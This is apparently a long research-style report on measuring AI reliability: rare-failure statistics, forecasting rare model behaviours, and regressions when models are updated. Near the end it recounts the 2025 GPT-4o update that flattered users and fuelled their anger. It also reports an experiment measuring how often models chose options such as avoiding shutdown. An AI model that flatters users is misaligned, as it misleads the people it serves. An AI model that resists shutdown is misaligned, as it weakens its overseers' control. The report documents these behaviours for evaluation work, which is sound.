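The tracker's figures partly support the objection. The six agents with accuracy above 65% have overall reliability scores between 0.84 and 0.87, and the nine less accurate agents score between 0.69 and 0.80. Part of this link comes from how the overall score is calculated. The Brier score makes up a third of it, and an agent that always states its true average success rate earns 0.84 on that part at 80% accuracy but only 0.75 at 50%. Among the six most accurate agents, though, higher accuracy brought no clear gain in reliability. The most reliable of them was right 74.6% of the time, and the most accurate,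 at 80.0%, ranked third in reliability.

The reply about harder tests is also weaker for someone who needs a system for one fixed job. A firm that only wants its invoices sorted doesn't care whether researchers have invented harder tasks, and a better model might eventually sort its invoices almost perfectly. The firm would then need to tell a system that fails once in a thousand invoices from one that fails once in a million.

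### Half the time or four times in five

METR measures the effect of a stricter standard in another way. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete 50% of the time and the length it can complete 80% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of about eleven.

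METR gets both figures from one curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 gives horizons of about seven minutes at 90% success and seven seconds at 99%. These extended horizons are only illustrative, because a few badly graded tasks could change them completely.

The measured horizons are uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours. In January 2026, a larger set of tasks raised the estimate to 5 hours and 20 minutes, and a correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to a fifth. Newer models have much longer 50% horizons, about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

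A horizon is also an average over many tasks, mostly in software. A model with a 27-minute horizon at 80% may solve the same four fifths of such tasks every time, or it may solve each of them four times out of five. It won't necessarily do as well on office work that takes a person 27 minutes.

### How many successes rule out a rare failure?

Suppose a system fails at a rate f, and each trial is independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below f, a tester needs enough trials that a system failing at that rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

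(1 − f)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 ÷ f

By the statistical rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% or more |
| 100 | 3% or more |
| 1,000 | 0.3% or more |
| 30,000 | 0.01% or more |

The first row applies to every agent that solved a GAIA task five times out of five. An agent with a 55% chance of success on each attempt would succeed all five times about one time in twenty.

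A system that meets the standard can easily fail the demonstration. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the number of trials required to about 47,000.

Running 30,000 trials of a chatbot is easy, but somebody has to check the answers, which would take a reviewer 300 working days at 100 answers a day. If the reviewer misses half of the failures, 30,000 apparently clean trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000.

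### Even odds of repeating the record

The rule of three limits the failure rate but doesn't give the chance that the next attempts will succeed. That requires an assumption about which success rates were plausible before the trials began. With a uniform prior, every success rate p between 0 and 1 starts out equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the probability density of p is (n + 1)·p^n. Averaging p^m over this density gives the chance that the next m attempts all succeed:

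P(m more successes) = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

These are the results after 1,000 successes in a row.

| Further attempts | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.1% |

A perfect record is therefore strong evidence that the next attempt will succeed, but weak evidence that a long run of attempts will all succeed. After n successes in a row, where n is large, the chance of n more is only just above one half, because a system that fails around once in n attempts would often have a run of n successes, and would also often fail at least once in the next n.

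Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the same result for running time in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Under a similar assumption of ignorance, a program that has run for t hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. They concluded that testing alone can't show that a program meets the extremely low failure rates that aircraft and nuclear plants require, unless the engineers had strong grounds for confidence before testing began.

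The even odds depend on the prior. Suppose an engineer gives a 50% chance that the program has no faults, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all success rates. After 1,000 successes, she should put the chance of 1,000 more above 99.9%. This prior can be reasonable for a short program that someone has proved correct, but it's hard to defend for a language model that gives different answers to the same request.

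### A billion hours and 275 million miles

Testing would take too long to show that the most dangerous failures are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without such an error, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

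In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) looked for a statistical way to show that software fails very rarely without an impractical amount of testing, and found none. Models that predict how reliability grows as engineers fix faults still needed far too much testing. They also considered having separate teams write versions of the same program, which then vote on the output. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 hours, and fail independently, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But confirming independence at such low rates would require just as much testing, and experiments had already shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

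Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their individual failure rates gives a much too low estimate of the chance that they all fail.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common, so the same test for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Test driving can provide good evidence about frequent accidents long before it provides much about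 fatal ones, and Kalra and Paddock recommended developing other kinds of evidence as well.

### When the old record stops counting

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, that they come from the same source as future use, and that the system does not change. Each assumption can fail for an AI system in ordinary use.

Trials are not independent if they repeat the same tasks. Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks 300 times each without a failure. That makes 30,000 trials, but if the system fails on particular kinds of task, only 100 of them are independent, and the tester can rule out only failure rates above about 3% of tasks. The repetitions are good evidence about those 100 tasks but add little evidence about a new one.

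People change how they use an AI system for the reasons discussed earlier, and a good record can itself lead them to do so. A manager who has watched an AI assistant summarise 500 short contracts correctly may start giving it long ones, or stop reading the originals. The 500 successes provide little evidence that it will summarise long contracts correctly.

An AI system changes whenever its developer replaces the model or edits its instructions. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about reliability holds only for the exact configuration that produced it. They want developers to document every change to the model, tools, documents or workflow and retest the affected parts. After a small change, some of the system's record probably still applies, but developers can't tell how much from the record alone.

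Rabanser and colleagues add that the engineering definition of reliability doesn't yet fit agents well, because it requires a clear definition of failure and a known range of demands. An agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule, and it may encounter websites and requests that nobody listed in advance. They therefore present their measures as a working substitute until researchers can specify what counts as failure and what demands an agent will face.

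### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A test that counts only passes and failures discards information about near misses. If a tester asks two questions once each, both may get safe answers even though the chance of a bad answer was 1 in 50 for one and 1 in a billion for the other. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to estimate what will happen when people ask far more questions than a developer can test.

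A question's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a particular behaviour. A developer can estimate it by asking the question many times. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, the developer can instead compute the probability directly by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token in that text. This can detect chances of one in many millions without millions of runs.

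The forecast relies on how the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of questions. Jones and colleagues found that its negative logarithm, −log p, tends to shrink by the same factor each time the number of questions increases tenfold. In the invented example below, it halves each time.

| Questions asked | Highest chance of failure on any one question |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
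| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who tests 1,000 questions can measure the first two rows and would almost certainly see no failures. The other two rows are the forecast. By contrast, the rule of three shows only that the average failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which would still allow 300 failures in 100,000 questions.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability to −log(−log p), then fit a straight line to the ten highest values in the test. The line is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in large samples. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of a few standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

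Small risks can also add up over many questions. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found high overall risks even where no single question was likely to cause a failure.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They compared it with a simpler forecast that fits a bell curve to all the test questions' converted values, not just the highest ones. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

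| What they forecast | Average error, highest values only | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance on any one question | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of questions above a chosen danger level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer (from 1,000 test questions) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, but a few very bad forecasts account for much of it. Of the forecasts of the highest chance on any one question, 72% were within a factor of ten. That share rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 questions to predict results for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure a developer who ought to worry.

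Those tests looked for one exact sentence or keyword. In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one question would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

They also wrote 100,000 ordinary instructions, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant with a certain personality, and measured how often the model chose options such as avoiding a shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest chance of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.14 when no instruction in the test had made the model choose such an option more than half the time, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The bell curve's error in those cases was 0.18,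 so the forecasts were only slightly better. A model's choice between two options may also differ from what it would do in a longer task.

The method has been tested only on forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many questions as the test contained, for example from 100 questions to 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect it to work beyond that range, but a chatbot that answers billions of questions a day handles at least a million times as many as a test of 1,000, and an error in the slope of the line affects the forecast more the further the line is extended. The line also depends on only ten values, so a different random choice of test questions can change the forecast considerably.

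The method would be harder to apply to ordinary mistakes than to dangerous chemicals. A program can search an answer for a keyword, but it can't easily recognise a wrong refund rule or a misread contract, so each of the repeated answers would need checking. The test questions must also come from the same source as later ones. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test questions from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that people may use a model in new ways once they see what it can do.

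## How can a better model get worse on what it used to do?

An update can raise a system's average score and still break tasks that the old version handled correctly for months.

### Sixty answers lost, 110 gained

Suppose a developer tests the old and new versions of a system on the same 1,000 questions. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 850.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
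|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 90 |

The 60 questions that went from right to wrong are negative flips, and the 110 that went from wrong to right are positive flips. The difference between them is the gain of 50. The two averages alone are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 150 negative flips.

The negative flip rate is the share of all questions that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, here 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6%. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced this measure for image classifiers, and most later work uses it. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses the conditional negative flip rate, which counts only questions that the old version got right, here 60 ÷ 800, or 7.5%. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*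 (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right, here 740 ÷ 800, or 92.5%.

The choice of denominator matters most when the old version solved few problems. Sheng and Lu compared two versions of a small model from the company Mistral on a maths test of 5,000 problems. They counted 248 negative flips, which are problems the old version solved and the new one got wrong. That is 5% of the whole test, but 55% of the problems the old version had solved.

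A paired significance test shows whether chance could explain the gain. It ignores the 830 questions on which both versions had the same result. If the versions were equally good, each of the 170 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 110 to 60 would occur only about twice in 10,000 comparisons. The new version is therefore almost certainly better on average, but the test doesn't show whether the 60 losses are acceptable, which someone has to judge by reading those questions.

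### Two networks with the same score

Some flips come from chance differences in training, as did the disagreements among D'Amour and colleagues' fifty networks. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of ImageNet's test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4%. If each copy was right on half of the images they disagreed on, replacing one with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2% and leave average accuracy unchanged.

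Ordinary training does nothing to prevent such flips because, as Bansal and colleagues point out, the usual loss function does not depend on the old version's answers. An error on an image the old version got right therefore counts the same as any other error.

Two versions still tend to fail on the same hard images. When Yan and colleagues trained the smaller ResNet-18 twice, the negative flip rate was 6.44%, compared with the 21% they would expect if the two models' errors were unrelated. Flips happen even when the new model is much better. Replacing AlexNet, an early neural network, with ResNet-152 greatly reduces errors, but about 3% of all test images still go from right to wrong.

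Negative flips become more common when an update adds categories. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a smaller margin, which is the raw score of the right category minus the highest score of any other. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a score of 4 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", a margin of 1. If the new version keeps those scores but adds "fox" at 3.8, the margin shrinks to 0.2, and a slight change in the scores can make the answer wrong. In their ImageNet experiment, adding categories produced a negative flip rate of 9.15% on the old ones.

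### Training the new version to agree with the old one

Developers can reduce flips by training the new version to produce outputs similar to the old one's, a technique called distillation. Ordinary distillation copies the old version's mistakes along with its right answers. Focal distillation, which Yan and colleagues propose, puts more weight on images that the old version got right. The loss for each image is:

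loss = −log(p) + (α + β × r) × ½ × Σ (new score − old score)²

Here p is the new version's probability for the right category, and r is 1 if the old version was right and 0 if it was wrong. The sum covers the raw scores of all categories. With the usual settings of α = 1 and β = 5, the loss penalizes a departure from the old scores six times as heavily on an image that the old version got right as on one it got wrong.

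These are the results for two ResNet-18 networks trained on the same data, where the old one had an error rate of 30.24%.

| How the new version was trained | Error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Double weight on images the old version got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |

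Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the flips at nearly the same error rate. But the new network was no better than the old one, so nobody would have had reason to install it. In a more realistic update, from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, focal distillation lowered the negative flip rate from 4.89% to 2.92% but raised the error rate from 25.85% to 26.53%, giving up about a sixth of the update's reduction in error. β also has to be chosen carefully, because raising it to 20 produced more errors and more flips than ordinary training.

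When an update doubled the number of categories, focal distillation helped much less, lowering the rate from 8.05% to 7.37%. Ricci and colleagues address this by adding a fixed bonus to the new categories' scores during training. This forces the model to learn wider margins for the old categories, and those margins remain after the developer removes the bonus. To protect performance on the new categories, they also distil from a second model trained normally on all categories. On ImageNet, this reduced the negative flip rate from 9.15% to 6.09%, with almost the same overall error.

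Ensembles reduce flips by averaging out the chance differences between networks. When Yan and colleagues made both the old and the new version an ensemble of 16 ResNet-18 networks, the negative flip rate fell to 1.70%. Part of the drop came from higher accuracy, but the flip rate kept falling as they added networks, even after accuracy had levelled off. Running 16 networks for every image takes too much computation for most products.

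Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, get a similar benefit from a single network by mixing the weights of the two versions:

mixed weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × new weight

If a weight is 0.2 in the old version and 0.6 in the new one, α = 0.25 gives 0.5. The developer has to start training the new version from the old version's weights, because two networks trained separately can reach equally good but distant solutions, and a mixture of the two may work badly.

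They tested this on RoBERTa, a language model that they trained to sort short texts into categories. On requests to a voice assistant, adding training data and retraining raised accuracy from 81.8% to 83.4%, with a negative flip rate of 3.3%. The mixture was equally accurate, but its negative flip rate was 1.4%. The developer can also change α after training, for example if users complain that familiar requests no longer work. The method did not help when an update added a fourth topic to a news classifier, where the mixture's negative flip rate was 3.6%, compared with 3.5% for ordinary retraining.

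### What fine-tuning does to other skills

Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The model uses the same weights for many tasks, so changing them to improve one task can make it worse at another. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on legal contracts. Each step lowers the loss on contracts, but some of the weights it changes also affect answers about cooking. If the fine-tuning data contains no cooking questions, nothing corrects the damage. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

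A developer can mix old examples into the new data, or penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for the old answers. Schumann and colleagues tested one such penalty on the voice-assistant requests. It gave a negative flip rate of 1.6%, almost as low as with mixing weights, but training took nearly twice as long. All their new versions were trained on the old examples as well as the new ones, so keeping the old examples does not always prevent flips.

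It isn't clear how well the size of the change in a model's output probabilities predicts forgetting. Sheng and Lu cite two 2025 studies that disagree. Shenfeld and colleagues found this measure a strong and consistent predictor, while Chen and colleagues found it limited and inconsistent.

Many companies leave the base model unchanged and attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one task, such as summarising conversations. When the developer releases a new version of the base model, the company has to train a new adapter. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found that after such updates, the new model got some cases wrong that the old one had got right (negative flips), even when the adapter's training procedure stayed the same.

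Their remedy is a compatibility adapter, which starts as a copy of the new adapter and is trained further on the same task. For each token in the training text, the program checks whether the adapted model's most probable token is the right one. If it is, training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the ordinary new version. If it isn't, training moves them towards those of the old version, which may have got that token right. This reduced the negative flip rate by up to 40%. One of the largest reductions was for an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, both 2023 models, on a test of language understanding.

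### Learning to abstain without losing right answers

Teaching a model one behaviour can weaken another. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model to answer multiple-choice questions about images. On a test with 5,626 answerable questions, fine-tuning corrected 57 wrong answers and made 29 correct ones wrong. When a question had no valid answer, the fine-tuned model correctly chose "none of the above" 54.63% of the time, down from 56.43% before.

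Zhang then tried to improve abstention without losing right answers. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a filter, a small classifier that uses the model's internal scores to estimate how likely a question is to be answerable. If the estimate is below a threshold, the filter replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". Zhang used separate questions to choose a threshold that limited how many right answers the filter could remove.

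| Method | Correct abstentions | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on abstention | 87.47% | 140 | 33 |
| Filter, no losses allowed when choosing the threshold | 61.94% | 0 | 0 |
| Filter, losses of up to 0.5% allowed | 74.05% | 8 | 0 |
| Filter at its default threshold | 92.16% | 298 | 0 |

The strict filter kept every right answer on this test but raised correct abstentions by only seven points. On two models without the earlier fine-tuning, it lost two right answers on one and four on the other, so a threshold that loses no right answers on one set of questions may still lose some on another.

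Further training also did better on a new set of images. It lost four right answers, corrected five wrong ones and abstained correctly more often than either version of the filter. The filter is therefore most useful when losing a right answer is much worse than answering an unanswerable question. The filter can only replace answers with abstentions, so it never corrects a wrong answer to an answerable question.

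### Five real updates

Sheng and Lu measured flips across five updates that developers had released, using six public tests of multiple-choice questions, maths and programming. The table shows the conditional negative flip rate on three of these tests, with the change in average accuracy in brackets.

| Update | Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Maths (MATH) | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
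| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 29.3% (+2.1 points) | 5.2% (+7.5) | 13.5% (+2.8) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% (−0.6) | 20.0% (+23.6) | 10.1% (+2.2) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 28.3% (+1.8) | 55.2% (+1.8) | 14.0% (+9.4) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 27.4% (+8.2) | 6.1% (+19.6) | 11.7% (+8.5) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% (+14.2) | 17.7% (+32.0) | 12.9% (+15.0) |

Average accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 cases, but every update also led to wrong answers on some questions the model used to get right. Google's Gemma gained 14.2 points on MMLU-Pro, yet the updated model missed a quarter of the questions the earlier version had answered correctly.

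They then looked for a signal that could warn of a flip when a question arrives. Some signals, such as confidence, come from one version alone. Others compare the two versions, for example by how much more probable the new version's answer is under the new version than under the old one. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 for separating flips from answers that stayed right. On the harder maths test and on programming, comparing versions often added information, but not for every update. No signal was best everywhere, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

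These figures apply only when someone already knows which questions the old version got right. Without that knowledge, the AUROC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. The old version's confidence also predicted poorly which programs would break, so flips don't happen only on questions it was unsure about.

A good signal would let a company send risky questions back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this in three cases, sending back 10% of the questions in each. In the only case with a clear gain, the old version repaired 5 of 17 flips and accuracy rose by 1.8 points, or three programming problems out of 164. They had chosen the signals after seeing the results, so this shows at most that the idea can work.

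The study covers only open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (weights), released between December 2023 and April 2025, and none used a reasoning phase before answering. The flip rates may differ a lot in the much larger models behind today's chatbots. Outsiders can't compute most of the signals for those models because the companies don't release the internal data.

### Why a flip can cost more than another error

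Users learn where they can trust a system, and a negative flip makes that knowledge wrong. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but its remaining errors are now among elderly patients, whose predictions she no longer checks.

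They tested this with a game in which paid participants had to spot defective objects with the help of an AI adviser. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Participants could also have the correct answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. The adviser was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice also earned nothing on average. To make money, participants had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

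Suppose a player has learned to follow an adviser on everything except blue squares, which make up 20 of every 100 objects. An update then raises the adviser's accuracy to 85%.

| Where the adviser errs | Advice accepted | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update, on all 20 blue squares | 80 right, 0 wrong | $3.20 |
| After it, on 15 of the blue squares | 80 right, 0 wrong | $3.20 |
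| After it, on 15 other objects | 65 right, 15 wrong | $0.20 |

The two updates are equally accurate, but the one that makes errors in new places wipes out nearly all of the player's earnings until she notices. In the experiment, the adviser's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Participants whose adviser made no new kinds of error did better than they would have without an update. Those whose adviser failed on new kinds of object did worse, although they recovered somewhat as they learned the new pattern of errors.

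The game probably exaggerates the effect for chatbots, because the adviser's errors followed a simple rule that players could see. Users can't form such precise expectations of a system that fails erratically, so an update disrupts them less. The effect should be strongest for people who do the same narrow task every day.

Even a change from one wrong answer to another can cause trouble. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that users learn to work around familiar mistakes. For example, someone who knows that an assistant always swaps the day and month can swap them back. If the new version gets the year wrong instead, swapping the day and month adds a second error. Echterhoff and colleagues therefore propose an extended rate that also counts cases where both versions are wrong in different ways.

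### How many flips are noise?

Testing each question only once before and once after an update can show answers flipping between right and wrong even if the model hasn't changed. A chatbot that answers a question correctly 80% of the time has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of getting it right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Comparing that chatbot with itself on 1,000 such questions would show about 160 negative flips and 160 positive ones.

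Developers can separate this noise from real losses by asking each question several times. A drop from eight correct answers in ten attempts to seven could easily be chance, but a drop from ten to two would happen by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 comparisons. Sheng and Lu cite Cacioli (2026), who adapted the Reliable Change Index for this purpose. In psychology, the index divides the change in a person's score by the typical size of changes due to measurement error alone. Cacioli argues that it is more reliable than counting flips from single answers. It needs many more runs, though, and a developer who tests 1,000 questions at the usual 5% level should still expect up to about 50 false alarms.

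Sheng and Lu ran the models at temperature zero, which removes most of this variation, but some of the old versions' right answers may still have been lucky guesses. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, the old versions got only 28% to 33% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The updated versions got 29% to 47% of those same questions wrong. If both versions guessed at random, the new one would miss 75% of the questions the old one got right, even though users would have lost no skill they could rely on.

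The flips between Yan and colleagues' two ResNet-152 networks also come from chance, but users would notice them. The randomness occurs only during training, so once a company installs the new network, it gets the same photographs wrong every time.

### When keeping old answers blocks progress

A company can reach a negative flip rate of zero by never updating its system, but it then gives up any gain in accuracy. Milder limits on change can also sacrifice some of that gain. Yan and colleagues replaced a ResNet-18 trained on half of the data with a ResNet-50 trained on all of it. Ordinary training cut the error rate from 35.3% to 23.8%, with a negative flip rate of 3.56%. Focal distillation lowered the negative flip rate only to 2.44%, and the error rate was 27.9%. Compared with ordinary training, the developer would avoid about 11 negative flips per 1,000 images and accept about 41 more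 errors.

The loss of accuracy can be smaller than this. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors to systems that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. They found that a developer could usually make an update somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, and that the loss grew as the penalty became stricter.

Some of the old model's right answers aren't worth keeping, because they came from a shortcut or a guess. In the earlier scanner example, if the two cues err independently, replacing the mark classifier with the lung classifier would cause about 140 negative flips per 1,000 patients at the first hospital. Avoiding those flips would mean keeping the shortcut that fails at the second hospital. A chatbot that starts saying "I don't know" where it used to guess correctly also adds negative flips, even if it avoids many more wrong answers.

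With 60 answers lost and 110 gained, the update is worth installing if a lost answer does less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a gained one does good. The harm and the good are probably about equal for a film recommendation, but a single lost answer about a drug dose that a nurse has stopped checking could outweigh all 110 gains.

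## What went wrong in documented regressions of deployed assistants?

Anyone can rerun the small open models that Sheng and Lu tested. Commercial assistants are harder to study, because the developer can change them at any time and only the developer can see the whole system. Four cases are unusually well documented. One is a 2023 dispute between two groups of academics. The other three rest mainly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their own mistakes, which outsiders don't have the data to check.

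### GPT-4 and the 500 prime numbers

In 2023, OpenAI offered developers two fixed versions of GPT-4, one from March and one from June. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared their answers to the same 500 questions asking whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

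The change could affect anyone whose software or prompts relied on GPT-4. Many users had suspected for a couple of months that the model was getting worse, and some believed OpenAI had degraded it to save money, which OpenAI denied. The paper appeared in July and seemed to confirm their suspicion. The dispute that followed was about tests run by outsiders, not by OpenAI.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. They tested the models on 500 products of two primes, leaving out those with small factors that would give the answer away. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". Both would have scored about 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, so the average would not have shown the apparent collapse.

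The programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. In a revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text from the programs and found that the share passing the tests rose from 52% to 70% over the same period.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour. In their view, a model gains its capabilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat for each update, while fine-tuning changes which capabilities it displays in response to a prompt. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost a capability, and in a talk that October they said that slightly different prompts could still elicit its capabilities. But fine-tuning can also damage skills, as the research on forgetting shows, and you can't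 tell from a failure on one prompt whether the model has lost a skill or only stopped displaying it.

The revised paper found large changes on tasks without the all-primes flaw. One task was to count the "happy" numbers in a range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. With an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Without the instruction, accuracy rose from 27.0% to 32.0%. The June version had therefore lost most of the instruction's benefit. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, but the loss would still harm a user who relied on that prompt.

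Small changes in format can also break software that reads a model's answers. GPT-4 followed an instruction to answer "yes" or "no" in square brackets 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the word. A question-answering agent's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June because the March version had often replied in a format the agent's software couldn't read.

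GPT-4's accuracy on US medical licensing exam questions fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Its answers to between 4.2% and 8.2% of all questions must therefore have gone from right to wrong (negative flips).

Chen and colleagues advised companies to monitor the models they depend on. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. Developers could keep using an old version for a while, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI maintained each for only a few months.

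An assistant's behaviour can also change while its model name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

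### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this pattern, called sycophancy, as pursuing human approval instead of better answers.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The invented scores below show how a shift in weights can have this effect.

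| | Main reward | User approval | Total with 20% weight on approval | Total with 40% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

With a 20% weight on approval, training makes the frank reply more likely. With 40%, it favours the flattering one.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions about maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of its launch tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

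OpenAI gave the user trial more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was weak evidence here because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new training also rewarded. A model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial, much as a model that relies on a shortcut passes a held-out test.

Users complained about ChatGPT's tone (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025), and OpenAI was also monitoring early use. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, and the episode lasted about five days.

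OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let behaviour problems block a release, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

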